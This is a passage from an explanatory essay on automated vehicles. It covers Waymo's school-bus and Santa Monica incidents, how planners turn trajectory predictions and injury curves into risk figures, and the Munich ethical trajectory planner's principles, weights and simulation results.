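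A case from January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin at 7:55 a.m. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in a control centre who can answer a vehicle's questions. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus.

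The car had correctly stopped, and it would presumably have stayed there if the assistant had said yes. The assistant's mistake led it to commit a violation. But the software was also uncertain about signals flashing in clear daylight, and it needed only a one-word answer to proceed. Changing the rule about priority vehicles would not have corrected either problem.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part the assistants played around school buses and on what criteria the software or an assistant could decide to pass one. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident, so there is no official finding on how much the assistant contributed or how often other assistants have made the same mistake.

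On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that all 2,895 vehicles under investigation use Waymo's fifth-generation system. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that they make up nearly three quarters of the company's own fleet.

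Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. Both statements can be true, because the later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March, and a vehicle can break the law without anyone issuing a citation. Schools were on holiday for part of the period since March. The query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate, and outsiders can't yet work out the trend because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

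Waymo has had a similar problem with floods. In May it reported a recall, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged, because its software could slow a vehicle for standing water on a faster road and then drive into the water. In June, another recall covered vehicles that could enter closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA (2026).

### Choosing the categories

Uber designed its software not to assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crossing. Waymo designed its software to include school buses among the vehicles a car should not hold up. These engineering decisions affect whom the car protects and whose journey it prioritises.

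In May 2026, a month before the final vote on the UN rules on automated driving, experts considered a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road user". It came from Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on how AI affects animals. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, since an annex lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also called the definition critical and questioned whether an ADS should have to respond to insects, for example. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal again at a meeting in Brussels in July.

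The point about insects is a fair objection to a definition that covers every animal, but not to a narrower one. The rules could cover animals above a certain size, which would suit engineers because sensors can measure size and because large animals can injure the people in the car. But a size limit would protect a cow and might leave out a cat. Definitions based on an animal's capacity to suffer or on whether it has an owner would produce different lists, and sensor data cannot show which list is right.

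The annex addresses only part of the proposal. A planner may need to predict a deer's movements to protect passengers, because hitting a deer could kill them. A hedgehog poses almost no danger to anyone in the car, so a cost function that counts only human injury and damage assigns close to zero harm to hitting one. If designers want the car to avoid hedgehogs, they have to put a value on the hedgehog itself. They also have to decide how hard the car may brake for one when another vehicle is close behind.

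Some caution about adding categories is reasonable, because a vehicle that braked for every small animal would annoy its passengers and could cause rear-end collisions. Uber's engineers had a similar worry about false alarms when they suppressed emergency braking. They accepted a slower response to real emergencies to avoid unnecessary braking, and relied on the operator to intervene.

### What better recognition can fix

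Engineers can repair many of these failures once they know about them. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that this version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and started braking more than four seconds before that impact.

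This test suggests that the original sensors had collected enough data to save Herzberg. But Uber ran it itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would have handled other unusual cases. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Larger models may reduce the need to add categories one at a time. A network trained on enough images and driving can learn to respond to a crossing guard's sign or a ball rolling into the road without an engineer listing either. It may also pick up combinations, such as a stopped bus with a child running towards it, that a list of separate objects would miss. This is a strong argument against treating any particular decisional limitation as permanent, since the next version may include what Cunneen, Mullins and Murphy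 described in 2019 as missing from a machine's categories.

The software in Waymo's recall already recognised school buses, so better recognition would not have prevented the fault. Vehicles drove off too soon because a change to the software's predictions triggered an older feature that had not caused this problem before. Engineers using a larger model would still need to test how each new release behaves around a stopped bus, including how long the vehicle waits.

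Waymo's supporters can also point out that people pass school buses illegally. In the January incident in Austin, the Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the stopped bus. Of the other five, three passed after the Waymo had stopped, a fourth passed before the assistant answered, and the fifth followed the Waymo. Education Week (2026) reported that some security videos of other incidents also show human drivers passing buses alongside automated vehicles.

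Waymo considered violations by human drivers before deciding on the recall, and said it believed the November update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations. It also told Bloomberg Government that its vehicles had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). That comparison covers every kind of street and does not show how the vehicles behave around school buses.

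To compare Waymo's vehicles fairly with human drivers, we would need each group's rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, measured in the same places. A single incident with five human violations is not enough to calculate the human rate. School districts' counts are also uneven, because they depend on cameras, bus drivers and police. Los Angeles schools told Education Week that they had no documented violations around their buses, which could mean that vehicles behaved better there or that fewer people were recording violations. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, the regulator could at least calculate Waymo's rate.

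## How the vehicle turns predictions into a risk figure

Once the software has labelled and tracked the objects around the car, it has to calculate the risk of each path the car could take. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have published a planner that does this, along with its code. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes every step from the prediction to the final score. Commercial systems differ in the details, and a learned driving policy may never produce a separate risk figure.

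### From possible futures to a chance of collision

The calculation starts with predictions of where each road user might go. A cyclist ahead might have a 90% chance of riding straight on and a 10% chance of moving out to pass a parked van. Nobody follows a predicted path exactly, so the Munich planner's neural network predicts a bell-shaped spread of positions around the most likely path.

The software then compares a candidate path with these predicted futures and calculates how likely the car is to touch someone. Suppose the car would pass the cyclist with a gap of one metre, and the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres (invented numbers). The cyclist would have to stray five standard deviations to reach the car. If the cyclist's position follows a bell curve, the chance of that is about 3 in 10 million.

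For a candidate path *u*, the full risk formula is

R(u) = Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼₖ × pⱼₖ(u) × Hⱼₖ(u)

where *j* numbers the other road users and *k* numbers the possible futures of each one. The probability of a future is *q*, the chance that the path leads to a collision in that future is *p*, and *H* is the harm to everyone in the collision. In the kerb example, holding 40 km/h had a *q* of 0.05, a *p* of 0.6 and an *H* of 100, which made 3.00.

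If the chance of hitting the cyclist is 2% at one moment, 3% a tenth of a second later and 2% after that, adding these gives 7%, which overstates the risk because it mostly counts the same collision three times. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore multiply probability by harm at each moment along the path and use the highest result. They treat collisions with different road users as independent.

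### The harm from an injury curve

An injury curve shows the probability of a particular injury at each impact speed. Researchers usually fit it by logistic regression, which produces an S-shape that is flat at low speeds, steep in the middle and flat again at high speeds, where the injury is almost certain.

The most recent curve for American pedestrians comes from Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. They used 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. For a vehicle and a pedestrian that are average for the sample, the probability of a serious or fatal injury at *v* km/h is

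P = 1 / (1 + e^(0.46 − 0.091(v − 42.8)))

*Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024) gives a pedestrian's risk of serious injury and death at different impact speeds. The chance of serious injury is about 10% at 15 mph, 18% at 20, 32% at 25, 50% at 30 and 67% at 35. The chance of death is 1% at 20 mph, 19% at 35 and more than 80% at 50.

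Engineers have to choose which of these outcomes to count as harm. In the kerb example, the invented harms were 100 units at 40 km/h and 30 at 25 km/h. The formula for serious injury gives 33% and 11%, nearly the same ratio. The formula for death gives about 2.6% and 0.4%, a ratio of six to one, so slowing down would bring a proportionally greater benefit if the planner counted only deaths. The Munich planner measures harm as the probability of a serious or worse injury. Its designers wanted to avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but this measure also counts a death and a badly broken leg as equal.

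The curve also depends on the vehicle. At 35 mph, a car of median height has a 52% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian it hits, and a median pickup, with a front end 13 inches higher, has a 91% chance. Monfort and Mueller think tall vehicles explain why their American curves show injuries at lower speeds than German ones do. An operator that moved its cars from Phoenix to Munich would have more reason to keep a curve fitted to its own vehicle than one fitted to the whole American fleet.

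In the American data, the odds of a serious injury also rise by about 3% with each year of a pedestrian's age. Geisslinger and colleagues follow ethics committees' recommendations and leave age and sex out of their harm formula, so their planner underestimates the harm to an 80-year-old. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16 because a bonnet that hits an adult's hip may hit a child's chest or head, so planners can't use their curve to estimate the harm to a child.

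For people inside vehicles, researchers use the sudden change in a vehicle's speed, written Δv, instead of the impact speed. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes it as the best available measure of severity short of sophisticated crash-test equipment. For vehicle A hitting B, with masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle α between their directions,

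Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2v(A)v(B) cos α)

If two cars of equal mass collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h, each car's speed changes by 50 km/h. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 96% of the impact speed and the car's by 4%.

A collision between two cars can injure people in both, and their risks can be combined in more than one way. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates the chance that at least one person suffers an injury of a given severity. If one person in each car has a 30% chance of such an injury, the combined chance is 51%, whereas adding the two risks gives 0.6 expected injuries. The "at least one" method suits a regulator who wants to limit the number of injury crashes, but it gives a crash that injures two people the same weight as a crash that injures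 one.

### What an average hides

The risk figure is an average over possible outcomes, most of which won't happen, and very different dangers can have the same average. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of 0.01 gives the same risk as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harm of 1, the worst on the scale. Many people would rather accept the higher chance of a bruise than the lower chance of death. The total also doesn't show how the risk is divided among the people on the road.

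One alternative is the maximin rule, which ignores probabilities and picks the path whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Used alone, it can give absurd results. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice between a 1% chance of a harm of 1 to one person and a certain harm of 0.99 to that person and everyone in a crowd. Maximin picks the second option, however large the crowd, because 0.99 is less than 1.

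Their later planner uses maximin as one ingredient. It adds a penalty for the greatest harm a path could cause, with that harm raised to a power of 1 or more. Because harm runs from 0 to 1, a power of 2 would turn a harm of 0.9 into 0.81 but shrink a harm of 0.3 to 0.09, so the penalty falls mainly on paths that could kill someone. This seems a reasonable compromise, though the mathematics doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

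### Passing a cyclist

Suppose an automated car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, with another car coming the other way. The planner compares three paths. On path A, the car passes close to the cyclist. On path B, it passes wide and so comes nearer to the oncoming car. On path C, it waits 30 seconds until the road is clear. The risks below are invented and are given in billionths of a death-equivalent, a unit that counts injuries as fractions of a death.

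| Path | Cyclist | Own occupants | Oncoming occupants | Total risk | Cost of risk | Cost of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass close | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 cents | 0 | 3.1 cents |
| B: pass wide | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 cents | 0 | 3.6 cents |
| C: wait | – | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 cents | 16.7 cents | 16.8 cents |

The cyclist's 2.0 on path A is the 3-in-10-million chance of contact from the earlier example, multiplied by a harm of 0.007.

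To compare risk with delay, the planner in this example converts both to money. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, currently gives $14.2 million per statistical life. A statistical life is a sum of small risks. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, they together value preventing one expected death at $14.2 million. The example values time at $20 an hour. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists a federal value of $21.80 per person-hour for personal travel in 2024 dollars, and its own value of $16.45 in 2021 dollars.

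Path A carries 2.1 billionths more risk than waiting, and that extra risk costs about 3 cents. Waiting costs about 17 cents in lost time, so the planner chooses Path A and passes close to the cyclist. It would wait only if time were valued at less than about $3.60 an hour, or a life at more than about $79 million.

Three cents is trivial for one pass. Over about 480 million such passes, the policy would save passengers some 4 million hours and cause one expected death, with cyclists bearing nearly all the risk. Whoever sets the price of delay decides whether that exchange is acceptable, perhaps without noticing.

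The US Department of Transportation publishes these prices for judging regulations and road projects, not for steering cars, and using them for steering has odd effects. Because time is priced per person, the delay would cost 50 cents with three passengers and nothing in an empty robotaxi, so the car would be more cautious around the cyclist when it was empty. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of time as a percentage of hourly income, so a planner that used local incomes would overtake cyclists more readily where its passengers earned more.

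The value of a life is also disputed. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. In 2023 the economist Kip Viscusi told the commission that its approach had "no sound rationale", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

Geisslinger and colleagues reject using money to weigh injuries against property, which they believe would violate human dignity under German law. Their planner has no dollar figure, but it still adds a risk term to terms for comfort and mobility (progress towards the destination). The weights on these terms determine how much risk the car takes to save a second, though this trade-off is harder to see than it would be in dollars.

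The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It rejects any path above that limit while a safer valid path exists, so the car stays behind the cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous, however long the wait. When no valid path remains, the planner ignores comfort and mobility and considers only risk. The limit protects the cyclist better than weighing risk against comfort and mobility would on its own, but someone still has to choose it. It can't be zero, because a car that accepts no risk never moves, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

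Human drivers make the same trade-off each time they overtake, and few would wait 30 seconds behind every bicycle. But a company makes the choice once for thousands of cars. A regulator could at least ask the company what number it chose.

### Where the figure goes wrong

The cyclist calculation is less precise than it looks because it depends on the far edge of a bell curve. If the true standard deviation were 25 centimetres instead of 20, the chance of contact would rise about 110-fold. The extra risk of path A would then cost more than $3, and the planner would wait. Engineers can tell 20 centimetres from 25 using a few hundred ordinary passes. They can't use those passes to check whether the bell curve still holds a metre out, where the cyclist has swerved round a pothole or fallen, because even ten thousand recorded passes might not contain a single such case.

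Averages over a test set can hide such cases. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined the errors of several prediction models on recorded traffic and found two clusters, one of small errors and one of large errors. The large-error cluster contained between 5.9% and 42.3% of the errors, depending on the model and the recordings. A model with a low average error may therefore predict poorly for whole stretches of driving.

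A predictor can also leave out the future that actually happens. In an example from *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025), a car turned left, but none of the model's predictions for it included a left turn. One had both cars in the scene suddenly driving backwards. Training had scored only the model's best prediction, so it did little to make the others realistic. The training recordings add to the problem because, as *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) points out, each scene normally shows only one outcome and not what else the driver might have done. The missing turn has a *q* of zero in the risk formula, so any harm from it, however severe, adds nothing to the risk figure.

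Even when the predicted futures include the one that happens, the predictor may give it the wrong probability. A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *CoSel* (2026) tested the calibration of a driving system that can combine a car's own detections with those of roadside sensors. The researchers sent imaginary cars at constant speed through 5,962 frames of simulated traffic and counted how many hit something. With the roadside sensors included, the actual collision rate was 24% where the system predicted 35%, and 57% where it predicted 75%, so it overestimated risk in the middle of the range.

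The system underestimated risk at the low end of its scale. When it used only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the paths it rated as zero risk led to a collision with another road user. Adding roadside sensors cut this to 2.9%. These figures are not crash rates, because the imaginary cars never braked and the other traffic couldn't respond to them. But errors in zero-risk ratings matter more than errors in the middle of the scale, because a planner is most likely to choose the paths rated zero.

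Engineers can correct some miscalibration after training. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) describes methods that adjust the network's scores to match what happened in a separate set of recordings, without changing the network itself. These methods should work for a predicted probability of 35% that ought to be 24%, but they can do little for a risk of two in a billion, because no set of recordings is large enough to check it.

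Other people also react to the car, but researchers mostly test predictors on recordings, in which nobody can respond to a new path, as *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) notes. On path B, the oncoming driver might brake on seeing the car pull out, so the true risk could be lower than predicted. On path A, a car passing a metre away might startle the cyclist into wobbling, which would make the true risk higher than predicted. A planner that uses fixed predictions misses both reactions, and in this example both errors make the close pass look better than it should.

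### The hidden child in Santa Monica

The risk calculation leaves out people the sensors can't see unless engineers account for them. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest assigning a slightly higher collision probability to paths that run close to hidden areas, which could lead the car to slow down before anyone appears.

This is meant for cases like the collision between a Waymo and a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, she crossed between the last of five queuing cars and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. Waymo says its vehicle, then doing about 17 mph, detected her as soon as she began to emerge.

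The company's comparison with an attentive human starts at that moment and leaves out how much the vehicle might have inferred beforehand. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school and turned left. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The safety specialist Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child stepping out between cars in these conditions is an ordinary event that a careful driver would expect. He raises the same issue about a robotaxi from Zoox, another American operator, that hit an opening car door six days earlier. A driver who had just watched that car being parked might have left it more room.

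By a rough calculation, slowing down would have cost little. Covering 50 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes 0.9 seconds longer, or half a cent of each person's time at $20 an hour. The Waymo was empty, so no passenger would have been delayed. At 15 mph, it would probably have stopped in time. On Monfort and Mueller's adult curve, an impact at 6 mph, roughly the Waymo's speed when it hit her, has about a 3% chance of causing serious injury. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death (an invented figure), slowing is worth half a cent whenever the chance of a child running out like this is above about one in nine million, as it surely is near a school at half past eight.

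So if a planner that gave ordinary weights to injury and delay failed to slow there, it probably underestimated the chance of a hidden child rather than giving too much weight to delay. It is less clear whether Waymo's planner made this mistake. The car was already travelling 8 mph below the 25 mph limit, which may have been caution or may only mean that it was still speeding up after the turn.

Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the vehicle had probably been speeding moments earlier, because the 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. That is possible, but the vehicle could also have left the zone at the legal speed, since a car accelerating gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs only about 4 metres to go from 15 to 17 mph.

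The girl's movements also affect the comparison with a human driver. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that, according to police, she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. If she was visible through a gap or over a bonnet a second or two earlier, an attentive driver might have started to slow then.

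NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution", and expects to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it follows speed limits. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that both investigations were still open in June. Koopman is probably right that a careful driver would have gone more slowly past that queue, but nobody has published the speeds of the human drivers who used the street that morning. The NTSB has footage from a school surveillance camera, which may show some of those drivers.

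## How risk is divided between road users

A car driving between a lorry and a cyclist can protect its passengers by moving away from the lorry, but that brings it closer to the cyclist. *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that this makes a collision with the cyclist more likely and raises the expected harm. bidt argues that ordinary choices about distance and braking therefore settle what counts as a fair division of risk. This can happen without anyone deciding it deliberately, because even a planner that keeps the car in the middle of its lane divides the risk.

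In the cyclist example, the close pass put nearly all the risk on the cyclist, and the wide pass moved most of it to the people in the two cars. Which pass is better depends on the rule for comparing them. The risks below are again in billionths of a death-equivalent.

| Rule | Pass close | Pass wide | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk (average of the three) | 0.73 | 0.83 | Close |
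| Least risk to the car's own occupants | 0.1 | 1.0 | Close |
| Least risk to whoever bears the most | 2.0 | 1.0 | Wide |
| Most equal risk (average gap between any two) | 1.27 | 0.33 | Wide |

A planner that minimises total risk and a selfish one both pass close to the cyclist here, so a company could defend a selfish choice as best for everybody. Waiting behind the cyclist carries a total risk of only 0.1, so it is at least as good as either pass under all four rules. The rules lead to different choices only once the planner has rejected waiting as too slow.

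### Five principles in one planner

The Munich planner of Geisslinger and colleagues combines several of these rules, because they believe that no single rule is fair in every situation. For *n* road users with risks *R*, least total risk is the average:

T = ΣRᵢ / n

Dividing by *n* stops the figure from growing just because the street is busy. Equal treatment is the average gap between any two people's risks:

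E = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2), summed over every pair

Priority for the worst-off is the maximin penalty described earlier, with *H* for harm and γ for the power:

M = (max Hᵢ)^γ

Unlike the third row of the table, this term uses harm alone. A head-on collision with the oncoming car would do far more harm than brushing the cyclist and is possible on either pass, so M would be much the same for both. The term probably does more to make the car drive slowly than to protect the cyclist.

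The responsibility principle gives a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger:

D = Σ(rᵢ × Rᵢ) / n

Here *r* runs from 0, for someone with no responsibility, to just under 1. The planner works out the area that each road user could reach in the next few seconds without breaking traffic law. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner holds that person responsible for it. Drivers of cars and lorries always carry a small *r*, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road, and so does a driver who could run into the vehicle in front. The full risk score is

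w₁(T − D) + w₂E + w₃M

where the three *w*s are weights. Because *r* never reaches 1, the planner never gains by adding to a responsible person's risk for its own sake.

Geisslinger and colleagues hope that the discount will discourage people from counting on automated cars to stop and stepping in front of them. But the discount would also have applied to Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing outside a marked crossing in Tempe, and perhaps to the nine-year-old in Santa Monica. The planner does not use age, so it would apply the same discount to a child's mistake as to an adult's. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger, and they leave the size of the discount for each kind of rule-breaking to later research.

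The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), tested it on a simulated country road with a slow scooter ahead and lorries coming the other way. The car overtook when there was no limit on risk, but stayed behind the scooter when the limit was one in ten million, even though it had no rule about overtaking. The planner has to look far enough ahead for this to work. When it planned one second ahead instead of two, it couldn't judge the danger of overtaking properly.

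### Finding the weights

Geisslinger tried to get the weights from the public through an online survey of nine questions, each about two strangers and two ways of dividing risk between them. In the sample question, option A gave one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other safe. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1. Both options have a total risk of 0.48, so minimizing total risk gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who cares most about equality should choose B, and someone who wants to avoid the worst harm should choose A.

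After removing people who had clicked through too fast, Geisslinger had 247 sets of answers. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. A mix of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of participants, against about 7% for random answers, so the principles seem to capture something about how people think. The averages are much weaker evidence, because four in five participants were men, most were in their twenties and most were German. Participants also disagreed widely, with weights for the worst-off spread over about 85 percentage points, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus.

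These weights favour the wide pass around the cyclist. If M is the same for both passes and nobody is responsible for the danger, the close pass scores 0.53 × 0.73 + 0.12 × 1.27 = 0.54, and the wide pass scores 0.53 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.33 = 0.48. Equality determines the result despite having the smallest weight, because the two passes differ little in total risk but a lot in how they share it.

The responsibility discount can reverse this. If the cyclist is breaking a traffic rule and the planner sets *r* at 0.5, the scores become 0.36 for the close pass and 0.44 for the wide one, so the car passes close. A cyclist who breaks a rule would get less room than one who obeys it, even though the same collision would hurt both equally.

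### The results in simulation

Geisslinger tested the planner with the survey weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others built by hand to be difficult. The same scenarios were used to test a standard planner with no risk term, a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car, and three more versions that each used a single principle. The table gives the total harm from all the simulated crashes, on a scale where a collision that almost certainly causes a serious injury counts as about 1.

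| Planner | Own car | Everyone outside it | Of these, pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

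Compared with the selfish planner, the survey weights cut the harm to unprotected people by 56% and raised the harm to the car's own occupants by 6%. Subtracting the table's figure for unprotected people from its figure for everyone outside the car shows that harm to the occupants of other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23. The planner therefore moved harm from pedestrians and cyclists to people in vehicles, including vehicles whose owners had no part in the choice. That may well be fair, since people in vehicles create most of the danger. Geisslinger did not report cyclists separately.

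Most of the benefit seems to come from simply counting everyone's risk. The planner that used only total risk did nearly as well for unprotected people and slightly better overall. Equality alone was best for unprotected people but caused much more harm to the car's own occupants. Used alone, priority for the worst-off did almost as badly as ignoring risk, as one would expect from a rule that doesn't consider probability.

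The result also depends on the weights. In the original test, Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight. The highest risks to people outside the car were well below those of the selfish planner, but the harm from actual crashes was about the same. They attributed the similar harm to an imprecise risk model and the small number of crashes.

Neither test predicts what would happen on real streets, because the other road users followed fixed scripts and never braked or swerved for the automated car. Some scenarios may also have been impossible to finish without a collision. Lowering the maximum acceptable risk to one in 100,000 cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but harm rose again to 12.73 when the limit was ten times stricter, probably because a car that slows down in scripted traffic can get hit from behind. The scripts also made it impossible to test the responsibility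 principle, the most contestable of the five.

Geisslinger found that the selfish planner and the one with survey weights usually chose almost the same path, and the difference in harm appeared only over many scenarios. A passenger or cyclist would therefore be unlikely to notice which planner was controlling the vehicle.

### From simulation to the road

No road test of the ethical planner appears to have been published. The Technical University of Munich announced in February 2023 that it would test the software on the street in EDGAR, a research vehicle based on a Volkswagen van (TUM, 2023), but Geisslinger's thesis, accepted in April 2024, still lists this as future work. EDGAR has driven with other software. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024), it stopped at a stop line that its ordinary planner would have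 ignored.

Speed may be one obstacle. The prototype needs about 2.7 milliseconds on one laptop processor core to assess each candidate path, so 100 candidates take more than a quarter of a second. The planner is supposed to produce a new path every tenth of a second. Nearly all the extra time goes on calculating the risks rather than weighing them against each other. Faster code that assesses many paths at once could probably solve this.

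Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies ethical risk control to reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error.

### Objections to the planner

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the Munich planner in the journal that had published it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the objection as being that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict in some scenarios.

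The Munich group does not seem to have published a reply, but Geisslinger's thesis contains an answer to the second part. The principles are meant to conflict, because each gives absurd results when used alone. A vehicle that followed only the equality principle would expose two people to certain and severe harm rather than give one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury and the other no risk. Adding the principles together lets each limit the others.

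That answer is reasonable, but it makes the first part of the objection more serious. The maximin principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to judge how a whole society should be arranged. He did not propose weighing it against total risk in a ratio of 35 to 53. Once the principles are added together in a weighted sum, enough of one can always outweigh another, and the philosophical arguments for each principle don't determine the weights. The planner still expresses a compromise clearly, but its philosophical sources don't show that the compromise is right.

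Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. This is partly unfair, because the planner calculates a separate harm for each party and estimates greater harm to a cyclist than to the people in a car. But it doesn't account for how much the other person knows. An automated car may have planned its exact path for overtaking through another driver's blind spot, while that driver has no idea the car is there.

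The planner developed by Tolksdorf and colleagues makes two estimates of risk for each possible collision. The first uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second uses that road user's likely uncertainty about the car. An egoistic version of the planner minimises only the first estimate, an altruistic version only the second, and a collective version the average of the two. They tested all three versions in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on an American highway.

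Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of the approaching traffic, while the collective car stopped and let another vehicle pass. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk and was only slightly better for other people than the collective version.

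The collective car was not always more cautious. It merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict what it would do, and slowed down and took a larger gap when they couldn't. By the same reasoning, it would give more room to a cyclist who had not noticed it behind them. But the planner has to estimate what the cyclist knows, and Tolksdorf and colleagues avoided that problem by setting the other road users' uncertainty by hand at low, medium or high. Their simulated traffic also followed fixed scripts, so the experiment shows what the car would do if its estimates were good, but doesn't test whether it can make good estimates.

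### Where people would put the car

Researchers have also studied what people consider fair by letting them position an automated car. In a German experiment, a representative sample of 1,807 people saw a picture of the car between two other road users and moved it left or right. They learned that a collision was very unlikely, that it was least likely in the middle, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The number of people in the vehicles on each side varied.

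When each side had one person, participants left the car almost exactly in the middle. When one side had more people, they moved the car towards the side with fewer, and moved it further when the imbalance was greater. This made a collision more likely but reduced the number of people it was expected to kill. Participants were therefore not simply trying to avoid a crash, the aim engineers usually give a planner.

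Participants did much the same when they had to imagine sitting in the automated car, although their choice raised their own chance of dying. In a follow-up, 92% of 108 participants correctly said that the middle was safest for them, so most seem to have understood the sacrifice. Earlier research on unavoidable crashes found that people approve of cars that save the most lives but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. People may be more willing to accept a small risk for others' sake than a certain death. It was also easy to be generous in the experiment, because participants were looking at a picture and lost nothing by moving the car.

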